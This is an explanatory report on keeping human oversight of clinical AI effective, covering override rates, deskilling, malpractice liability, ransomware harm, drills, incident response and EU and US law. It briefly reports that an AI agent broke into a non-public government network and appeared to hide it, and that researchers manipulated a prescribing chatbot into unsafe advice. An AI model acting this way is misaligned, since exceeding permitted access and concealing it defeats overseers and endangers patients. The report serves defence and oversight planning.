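Reader studies can compare each decision with a known diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

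| Clinicians | Initial disagreements | Rejected the AI's answer | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Clinicians' final diagnosis was correct 95.9% of the time when they yielded to the AI, but only 31.7% of the time when they rejected its answer. The professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as the senior residents, but were no more likely to be right when they did.

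*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar problem in a video experiment on Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in 15.95% of decisions.

A hospital that saw such results might reasonably tell its staff to override the AI less often. That would make them more accurate while the AI worked well, but it would also weaken their habit of overriding it, which they would need most if someone tampered with the AI.

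### Why neither a high nor a low rate proves good oversight

The Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to possible sepsis, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later test on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

The same override rate can result from careful review or from alert fatigue. Suppose two wards each receive 100 sepsis alerts, 12 of them correct, and staff on both wards override 88. On one ward, staff examine every patient, dismiss the 88 false alarms and treat the 12 patients with sepsis. On the other, staff are tired of the alerts and dismiss 88 at random, including 10 or 11 of the 12 real cases.

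An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous. Sánchez points out that it may reflect uncritical acceptance, an accurate model, simple cases, or a workflow that gives clinicians no opportunity to disagree. He therefore recommends studying override rates alongside clinical audits rather than judging performance by the rates alone.

Override rates also don't count omissions, and the sepsis model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes.

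### What override counts can reveal about an attack

A hospital could still watch for sudden changes in its own rate. Suppose clinicians review 200 AI recommendations a week and usually override 10% of them. The hospital should expect 20 overrides, give or take some random variation:

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4

An alarm set at 29 overrides a week, about two standard deviations above normal, would go off by chance once or twice a year. If an attacker targets three patients in one week and clinicians override all three bad recommendations, the count rises by three and the chance of an alarm that week goes from about 3% to about 9%, but the clinicians have already protected the patients. If they accept all three, the count doesn't rise and an alarm is no more likely than usual.

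A broad attack could be much more visible, depending on what the clinicians do. The table assumes they keep overriding 10% of the recommendations the attacker hasn't touched.

| Invented week with 200 recommendations | Expected overrides |
|---|---|
| No attack | 20 |
| 3 bad recommendations, all overridden | 23 |
| 60 bad recommendations, half overridden | 44 |
| 60 bad recommendations, 10% overridden | 20 |
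| 60 bad recommendations, none overridden | 14 |

44 overrides would certainly set off the alarm. But if the attacker's recommendations are no easier to recognise than the AI's usual ones, the count stays at 20. If they are so plausible that clinicians accept them all, the count falls to 14, which looks like a week when the AI performed unusually well.

In Barrit and colleagues' experiment with a hostile chatbot, physicians avoided the harmful option about half the time, although only two of the 225 suspected manipulation. This is mildly encouraging, because a hospital that counts rejected suggestions can add up many rejections that nobody found suspicious individually. However, a doctor who ignores a chatbot's suggestion doesn't press a "reject" button, so the hospital may have nothing to count.

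Counting overrides over a longer period helps detect slow attacks. If the attacker kept targeting three patients a week and clinicians overrode every bad recommendation, there would be about 590 overrides after 26 weeks instead of 520, more than three standard deviations above normal. But half a year is a long time to wait, and the calculation assumes that the usual override rate stays at 10%.

A hospital's override rate probably won't reliably show whether its AI is under attack. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* compared clinicians' readings of stress echocardiograms (heart ultrasound scans) with an AI's and found that disagreements were concentrated among patients with several cardiovascular risk factors or established coronary artery disease. An influx of such patients could raise the override rate without any attack. The cardiologists surveyed for the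 study also said they would most often order further tests if the AI contradicted them, a response that a hospital would miss if it counted only outright rejections.

Counting each drug or diagnosis separately makes a small attack easier to see. If a hospital handles five recommendations a week for a rare drug and usually overrides 10% of them, three overrides in one week would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But a hospital that watched 100 such drugs would see an average of nearly one chance cluster like this a week, and staff would have to investigate each one.

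### Time and workload

Checking poor alerts takes a lot of time. At the sepsis model's accuracy, a clinician checks about eight alerts for each patient who has sepsis. If each check takes five minutes, finding one case takes about 40 minutes. Some of the clinicians who overrode the blood pressure alert complained that it disrupted their work.

AI can also save time, and hospitals may come to depend on that. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists per mammogram. With AI, radiologists found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0) and had 44% less reading to do.

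This is an excellent result in normal operation, but during an attack it means that fewer human readings are available to catch a tampered AI's errors before they affect the patient. A screening service that had reduced its staff to match would need about 79% more reading capacity to return to its old method, so it might be slow to switch the AI off on suspicion alone.

These figures show how AI changes the checking workload, but they don't measure how many more wrong recommendations clinicians accept when hurried.

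### Loss of unaided skill

If an attacker makes an AI stop flagging cancers, patients depend on the doctor's ability to find them without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether regular use of AI weakens that ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

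The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* reports that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that after the introduction, procedures were done with or without AI at random. The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such procedures in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

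Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but AI may not be the cause. Sánchez notes that the patients may have changed between the two periods, or that detection may vary with the season or have been declining anyway. A comparison group of doctors who never received the AI would have helped to rule out these explanations.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 29.7% of procedures before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

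Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided performance after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish study measured it while doctors were still using AI for other patients. Both results could be right if doctors become less watchful while they have AI and recover once it is gone. The Polish study is more relevant to an attack, because a doctor whose AI has been compromised probably still thinks it is helping.

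The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. For the six experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline limited to those.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year observational study in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced AI. This study is closer to a repeat of the Polish comparison and contradicts its result more directly. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. On balance, the Polish result is a reason to measure unaided skill, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes that skill.

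### Minimum unaided practice

Airlines faced this problem decades ago, when pilots who relied on automation became slower to notice faults and less prepared to take over. Part of their response is to encourage pilots to fly manually on some routine flights, for example in good weather. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues propose that clinicians likewise handle a minimum number of cases without AI. Hospitals could set this minimum and use the results to track each clinician's skill. They could also introduce unannounced breaks from AI, which overlap with rehearsals for system failure.

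The idea's value in medicine is unproven. Ong and colleagues offer it as something to consider, and Sánchez proposes similar regular audits of unaided performance but calls them a research question rather than a ready standard. Nobody has established how many unaided cases a clinician would need. Regular benchmarking is practical in some settings, though, since the UK's diabetic eye screening programme already does it for the people who grade its images.

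The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided practice protects doctors' skills. Its doctors each performed about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after the AI was introduced, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, that amount of practice didn't prevent it.

Measuring one doctor's skill would also be slow. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it. A doctor who performs 34 every three months would need six years to complete the second set. A hospital could detect such a decline across a whole department much sooner, but it couldn't tell which doctors needed help.

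Cases that doctors assess without AI help may be more useful for checking the AI. The hospital could run the AI on these cases too, but hide its answers until the doctor has recorded hers. If someone has tampered with the model, the AI and the doctor will disagree more often, even if its advice would persuade any doctor who read it. This would work much less well if the attacker had altered the scan itself.

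### Fear of being sued

A doctor who is fairly sure the AI is wrong may still hesitate to say so if she expects a court to side with it. The Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research on this risk. The research used simulated cases and mock jurors, not real lawsuits.

The main study, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

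When both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but a third did when told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong.

In all these versions, the patient really did have a bleed, so a radiologist who overruled the AI was rejecting a correct warning. If an attacker makes the AI report a bleed that isn't there, a radiologist who rejects the report harms nobody and is unlikely to be sued. But she doesn't know in advance whether a warning is correct, so the fear of being sued can push her to accept false warnings as well as correct ones.

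*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,202 members of the US public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians, who resemble the court-appointed experts in German malpractice cases. Each participant read one version of a case in which a cancer patient suffered harm after chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

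When the AI recommended the standard dose, US participants gave a doctor who accepted it an average rating of 5.45 and one who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were about equal, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. German physicians showed much the same pattern. So if an attacker instructed an AI to recommend unusual doses, a doctor who refused to follow it would not be at any clear legal disadvantage.

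A doctor who accepts an AI's recommendation for a nonstandard dose gives the patient the same treatment as one who rejects a recommendation for the standard dose. US participants rated accepting the nonstandard advice 0.42 points higher than rejecting the standard advice. German physicians also rated it significantly higher, but the German public did not. For the first two groups, the AI's endorsement made an unusual dose look more defensible, which is useful to an attacker who wants doctors to prescribe one.

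It is uncertain how these judgments would carry over to real courts. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, but gives no outcomes.

Doctors' organisations take the risk seriously. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, warns that clinicians could face allegations whether they reject the AI or follow it (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline an AI's recommendation. But the juror experiments measured how people judge doctors, and did not test whether fear of that judgment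 makes doctors override AI less.

Reviewing the scan twice may reduce the radiologist's legal risk. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study in which Bernstein's team reused the brain bleed case. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault if she had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% if she had reviewed it twice. That 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier study when there was no AI.

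Reviewing every scan twice would use up some of the time that hospitals buy AI to save. AJMC (2026) points out that it is unknown whether a second review would protect a radiologist when the AI fails to flag an abnormality. An attacker who hides a cancer from the AI causes this kind of failure.

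## Incidents, drills and outages: care when the AI cannot be trusted

A hospital that discovers someone has tampered with its AI still has to treat its patients that day. Hospitals have very little real experience of this with clinical AI, but a great deal of experience with attacks on their ordinary computers. A few research teams have also staged drills in which equipment sits idle or shows false readings.

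### Security failures of clinical AI so far

As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attack on clinical AI harming a patient. Most known security failures are demonstrations by researchers or accidents with private data.

The case closest to a real attack involves Doctronic, a New York company. In a Utah state pilot, its AI renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor's direct sign-off. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard, a security company, got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and spread false claims about vaccines.

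Mindgard did not test the version that Utah uses. In *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (MedCity News, 2026), Doctronic said that the Utah version can only renew drugs a patient already takes, from a fixed list of 190, and cannot change a dose. The programme also excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. If Doctronic is right, a manipulated chatbot might recommend a triple dose, but no pharmacy would receive an order for it. No independent party seems to have checked this. Mindgard sells AI security tools, Doctronic employs the physicians who review the AI's work, and Mindgard's founder said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

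Outside Utah, a physician reviews every prescription before authorising it. This review is a safeguard, but Axios notes that a malicious user could also distort the AI's medical summaries, which the physician may rely on.

The accidents mostly exposed data. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, describes a meeting agent that used an old calendar invitation to join a 2024 call between hospital physicians in Ontario. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation blocked an AI decision-support tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records.

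Bettelheim also reports a case in which the AI was the intruder. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government network in the summer of 2026 and appeared to try to conceal what it had done.

| Incident | What kind of event it was | Clinician between the AI and the patient | Patient harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|
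| Doctronic's public chatbot | Researchers' demonstration | Yes, except that Utah renewals need no direct sign-off | None |
| Meeting agent in Ontario | Accident | No, the agent sent the email itself | Loss of privacy |
| Blocked decision-support tool in the US | Misuse by a physician | Yes, the tool only gave advice | Privacy lapse, no physical harm reported |
| OpenAI agent in Australia | Unauthorised access by an AI | The agent had no role in patient care | None reported |

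This short list is weak evidence that attacks are rare, partly because the people best placed to notice one seldom file reports. *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies* (Straw, Dobbin and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that manufacturers, rather than the clinicians treating patients, file 96.6% of the reports in regulators' databases of device problems. Some hospital staff have also said they were afraid of losing their jobs if they reported problems during a cyberattack, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

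Still, safety organisations worry more about ordinary use. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the year's biggest health technology hazard.

### What ransomware does to patients

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays. Criminals have used it against enough hospitals for researchers to compare the victims with other hospitals.

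*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, studied 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In the first week of an attack, patient numbers fell by 17% to 25%, and ambulance arrivals at the emergency department fell by 26%. Patient numbers recovered within two to three weeks.

An attack's effect on deaths is harder to measure, because the hospital turns some patients away and those it still admits may be sicker than usual. McGlave and colleagues therefore studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have affected who they were. They compared these patients' death rate with that of patients discharged in the previous five weeks, then subtracted the corresponding difference at hospitals that were not under attack. One version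 used other hospitals in the same state for comparison, and another used hospitals that were attacked later.

| Medicare patients already in hospital | Extra deaths per 1,000 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, compared with other hospitals in the state | 8 | 21% |
| All attacks, compared with hospitals attacked later | 12 | 36% |
| The 31 most disruptive attacks | 13 to 19 | 36% to 55% |
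| Black patients | 22 to 23 | 62% to 73% |

The 21% increase could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes the abstract of a newer version of the study, which gives an increase of 34% to 38%. The 2026 review by Straw and colleagues cites the same research's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the study period, or about one a month.

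However, McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The harm may have been limited to the hospital stay. But hospitals may also have kept some dying patients who would normally have gone home or to a hospice, which would move deaths into the hospital without adding any. One clinician quoted in the 2026 review needed six hours to move a patient to comfort care during an attack.

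The damage also spreads to hospitals nearby. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near hospitals under a month-long attack. They recorded 6,114 visits before the attack and 7,039 during the attack and recovery, when waits were longer and more patients left without being seen. The American Hospital Association (2023) adds that the departments handled more suspected strokes. The study compared the same departments over time, so other changes could explain part of the increase.

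The evidence is mixed on whether deaths rise at hospitals near one under attack. Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, in which the share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at these neighbouring hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Both findings could be right, because people in cardiac arrest are a tiny share of all patients and even short delays endanger them. The 4.5% may also be based on very few people, since one survivor out of 22 would give that figure.

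Some attacks do much less damage. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected English hospitals and no significant change in total activity across the health service. In the first week of a ransomware attack, admissions fell by similar proportions at rural hospitals (14.7%) and urban ones (16.9%), according to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*. But the 2026 review notes that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times farther away for rural patients.

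Researchers can rarely tie a particular death to an attack. NPR (2023) described most evidence of such links as anecdotal or the subject of lawsuits, including one over a baby who died in Alabama in 2019. The 2024 attack on Synnovis in the UK is a clearer case. It led to cancelled transfusions and operations, and Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

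### How losing an AI tool differs

A hospital that loses only an AI tool still has most of the systems that ransomware disables. In the attacks that Straw and colleagues reviewed, staff lost the use of patient records, telephones, laboratory systems and fetal monitors. A radiologist whose AI is off still has the scan, the patient's notes and a phone. Death rates from ransomware therefore probably overstate the danger of losing one AI tool.

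The difference shrinks if the AI can write to the patient record, because the hospital may then have to disconnect far more than the AI. Scripps, a hospital in California, told NPR that it had taken its network down after a breach to prevent further damage, then brought it back in stages.

Falling back on older methods also causes errors. During some attacks, clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and laboratory staff received more specimens with the wrong name or case number. If staff missed a patient's allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. In one study of patients with hip fractures, the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards.

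Ransomware also differs from most attacks on clinical AI in that everyone soon knows about it, because the criminals have to announce themselves to get paid.

### Nurses with falsified monitors

Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, simulated an unannounced attack on patient monitors. The attack did not target AI, but it presented nurses with the same problem, because the equipment seemed to work while giving false information.

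Twenty intensive care nurses at a German hospital each worked a mock night shift with three patients played by actors. The nurses believed the study was about improving workflows. The patients' monitors sounded alarms one after another and showed dangerously low blood pressure, although the patients seemed well. Then all six monitors on the ward sounded at once.

For about four minutes, the alarms came from one patient after another, and no nurse rejected the readings. After all six monitors had sounded, 12 of the 20 nurses stopped trusting them. Of the other eight, four stopped acting because they were uncertain and frustrated, and four kept giving treatment that would have harmed a real patient. This final stage lasted another four minutes on average.

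The nurses had help that a real ward might not provide. A colleague who was secretly part of the experiment gave hints, and all eight nurses who failed had heard a strong one, such as a suggestion that something might be wrong with the monitors. Six patients' blood pressure collapsing at the same moment was also a conspicuous clue, which an attacker who falsified only one patient's readings would not provide.

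The nurses had a manual blood pressure cuff within reach, and the attacker could not alter its reading, but only five of the 20 used it. Four of those five then rejected the monitors. The fifth noticed the mismatch, couldn't explain it and stopped acting altogether. Nurses therefore need to be told to take a manual reading and to know in advance what to do if it contradicts the monitor.

In the final stage, the nurses who succeeded spent more time at the central station, which showed every patient's readings, and talked more to their colleague and patients. The 60% success rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 nurses at one hospital.

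### What the other drills add

*Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated, visible outage. An intensive care physician had to treat four patients without electronic records, laboratory results, imaging or the usual means of communication. Some bedside tools still worked, including an ultrasound machine and a glucose meter.

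The physician managed all four patients, but did not immediately suspect a cyberattack, despite having worked through a real ransomware attack and hearing an overhead announcement that the network was down. The delay did little harm here, because the missing systems forced the physician to change methods anyway. A single participant can't show how well others would cope.

Neither drill tested whether training helps. Straw and colleagues came closer to testing this in their UK simulations, in which 14 clinicians and medical students dealt with faulty devices and other harms from technology. Participants tended not to suspect the technology. One recalled a real case in which a ventilator broke and staff took an hour to work out what was wrong.

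After half a day of training, the participants rated their awareness, knowledge and ability to manage such cases significantly higher. But they were rating themselves, and the study had no comparison group. It doesn't show that they would notice a fault any sooner, and none of its four scenarios involved an attack on hospital equipment.

### Deciding when to start

Staff switch to paper forms when an outage takes their screens down, but if an attacker quietly changes an AI's advice, the screens look normal and nobody starts the downtime procedure. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, one hospital security chief says that his organisation plans to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them, and another recommends rehearsing recovery plans. Both are sensible, but silent corruption can continue for months without anyone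 realising that they need to use the recovery plan.

The hospital therefore needs a trigger that doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. For example, staff could call one number whenever they can't explain why a fresh measurement contradicts the AI. The person who answers can then see a pattern across patients, as the successful nurses did at the central station.

Suppose ordinary faults cause one such call a month about a particular AI tool. If calls arrive at random, two on the same day would happen by chance only about once every five years. The hospital could therefore safely pause the tool whenever it gets two calls in a day. This rule wouldn't catch an attack on a single patient, so the clinician who makes the call should also stop using the AI for that patient straight away.

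### Who may switch the AI off

There seems to be no tested procedure for a hospital whose AI is running but can't be trusted. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit standards organisation, plans to publish security guidance by the end of 2026. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (University of Minnesota School of Public Health) describes a planned survey asking physicians at attacked hospitals what helped them keep treating patients. In the meantime, the outages and drills suggest a sequence of steps, though this is an inference.

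Any clinician should be able to stop using the AI for their own patients without giving a reason. At all hours, a named person on duty should be able to pause it across the hospital without proving an attack. In the hypothetical attack, 1,000 recommendations led to 100 harmful decisions instead of the usual 8. If the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a week, each day of waiting for proof would lead to about 13 extra harmful decisions.

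Pausing the AI has drawbacks too, especially where the hospital relies on it to get through the workload. The person on duty should know in advance how each service will run without its AI, and for how long. Once they decide to pause it, technical staff cut off the AI's access from outside and hold any of its orders that nobody has carried out yet.

They can only do this for tools they know about. Bettelheim reports that in a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, 72% said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells digital security and so has an interest in a high figure, but a hospital can check its own position by trying to list every AI tool in use.

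### Telling staff

Attacks have knocked out email, paging and landlines. In South Africa, clinicians resorted to Gmail and social media, which broke data protection rules. Hospitals should have another way to reach staff, such as loudspeakers, printed notices or someone walking from ward to ward. They should avoid any channel the attacker may control.

The wording of the message to staff matters more when an AI tool cannot be trusted than when it is unavailable. Staff who hear only that "the AI is down" may keep acting on advice it gave that morning. The message should name the tool, give the time from which its advice is suspect, and tell staff what to use instead and whom to call.

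### Which data to trust

Staff should judge each piece of information by whether the attacker could have changed it.

| Information | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Examination of the patient, or a manual blood pressure reading | Use it |
| Result from a bedside meter with no network connection | Use it |
| Laboratory result in the patient record | Confirm it with the laboratory by phone |
| Notes and scans from before the suspected start of the attack | Use them if a protected copy exists |
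| Notes and scans from after that date | Confirm anything a dangerous decision depends on |
| The AI's advice, summaries and confidence scores | Don't use them |

Notes that a clinician signed may still contain text that the AI drafted, so a signature alone doesn't make them independent.

Confirming every piece of information would bring a hospital to a halt. When ransomware hit a hospital in Dax, France, staff lost the digital records that showed which surgical equipment was sterile, according to the 2026 review by Straw and colleagues. They had to cancel operations, although much of the equipment may have been sterile. A hospital can avoid some of this disruption by deciding beforehand which information to confirm first. For example, staff would confirm an anticoagulant dose before a routine cholesterol result.

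### Reviewing recent decisions

Switching the AI off doesn't undo the decisions it has already influenced. In the nurses' drill, only two of the 12 who rejected the monitors corrected treatment they had given earlier, though some of the others may have had nothing to correct. Staff on a busy ward can easily forget to check earlier treatment unless someone has the job of organising it.

The review of the AI's recommendations should go back to when the tampering began. If nobody knows when that was, it should start from the last time the AI passed a test that the attacker couldn't have influenced. An AI that makes 1,000 recommendations a week makes about 4,300 a month. Checking them all at five minutes each would take nearly 360 hours, so the hospital has to decide which to check first.

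It makes sense to first review decisions that clinicians can still change, such as drugs that patients are taking and operations planned for the next few days. Cases the AI cleared should come soon after, because a patient with a missed cancer gets sicker while waiting. Cases where the harm is already done can wait longer, but those patients need to know what happened.

As with any second review, reviewers should reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. If the attacker could have altered the original scan or test result, the hospital needs to repeat the scan or test. The review depends on protected logs that show which decisions involved the AI.

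### What the hospital must show before the AI returns

A supplier's assurance that it has fixed a flaw is not enough, so someone independent of the supplier should repeat the original attack and confirm that it fails. Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January 2026 and received an automated message two days later saying that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the ticket again two days later. In March, Mindgard's researchers told Axios that the flaws persisted.

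The hospital also has to show that the AI gives good advice again, which is harder. Suppose it tests the AI on 300 cases that the attacker never had access to and finds no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, which is ten a week if the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a week. A poisoned model could also pass all of these tests, so the hospital should find out what the attacker changed and restore a version from before the change. If it can't do either, it should replace the model.

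Staff could then run the AI for a while with its answers hidden from clinicians, and compare those answers with the clinicians' own. After that, the AI could return in stages, starting with uses where a mistake would do little harm. Both a clinician and a security specialist should have to approve its return.

New security measures can themselves slow care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity enhancements linked to uptick in 30-day mortality rates, study finds* describes a study of 3,025 US hospitals, of which 311 had suffered a data breach. At the breached hospitals, the time patients waited for an ECG rose by 2.7 minutes, and a delay remained three to four years later. The study linked the delay to security changes made after the breach. A hospital that adds logins and approval steps before restoring its AI should therefore measure how long urgent care takes before and after the change.

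## Laws, professional guidance and the dispute over final authority

The law often leaves it unclear who is liable when a compromised AI harms patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey of its European region, released in November 2025, in which only four countries reported having liability standards for AI errors. Laws meant to prevent the harm are more developed, and they mostly bind developers and hospitals. Most of what the medical profession has written about doctors' own responsibility is advice.

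### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is a safety law. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that the Act doesn't directly determine who pays after an injury, but the duties it assigns can influence that decision.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, called providers, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must build in the means of oversight where technically feasible, and identify any measures that the hospital has to take itself. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that Article 14 gives no detailed guidance on how to do this in practice.

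The article's one rule about independent checks covers remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place, but not medical uses such as cancer diagnosis. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail, such as adversarial images.

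The EU AI Act covers human oversight in Article 14 and resistance to attacks in Article 15, but neither article connects the two. A provider could show that its model resists known attacks and that its stop button works, without testing whether doctors notice when an attack gets through.

Article 26, as summarised in Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs may be too little to trace a slow attack. Abtahi and colleagues estimated that a poisoned pneumonia detector might go unnoticed for six to 12 months, by which time a hospital that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the earliest evidence.

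None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The later date applies to medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, which include most diagnostic software. A hospital that buys an AI scan reader today therefore relies on EU medical device law, which has more general requirements for software security.

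### What US law requires

US law regulates some medical software less strictly if clinicians can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026.

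This exemption is reasonable for ordinary errors but much less so for attacks. If the agent that read the falsified referral letter only gave advice, it could show the doctor the whole basis for its recommendation, which is the patient's kidney function, her weight and the dosing rule. The doctor could review all of it and still agree with a wrong recommendation, because the numbers in the letter are false.

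The security law for medical devices also doesn't cover exempt tools, because they aren't legally devices. Since 2023, that law has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the device's software components. The agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling and security testing, though manufacturers may meet the law in other ways.

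A lot of clinical AI is outside device regulation. Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the examples of emergency department risk scores, which hospitals often develop themselves, and general-purpose chatbots that doctors use in primary care.

Hospitals have their own security duties regardless of the software's status. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires them to protect electronic patient information from improper alteration and to have a contingency plan for emergencies. States are adding to these duties. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that 30 state legislatures passed 115 measures on AI in 2026, and that human oversight in health care was among the most common subjects. Starting in January 2027, a new California law will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use clinical AI.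 The law will protect doctors from employers who tell them to follow the AI, but it won't help them if an attacker controls the AI.

Guidance on AI security for the health sector is voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published advice on using AI responsibly, which covers data security and continued monitoring. Two months later, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group that works with the US government on security, outlined guidance it planned for 2026, including playbooks for incidents such as model poisoning.

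| Text | Binding? | Who has to act | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
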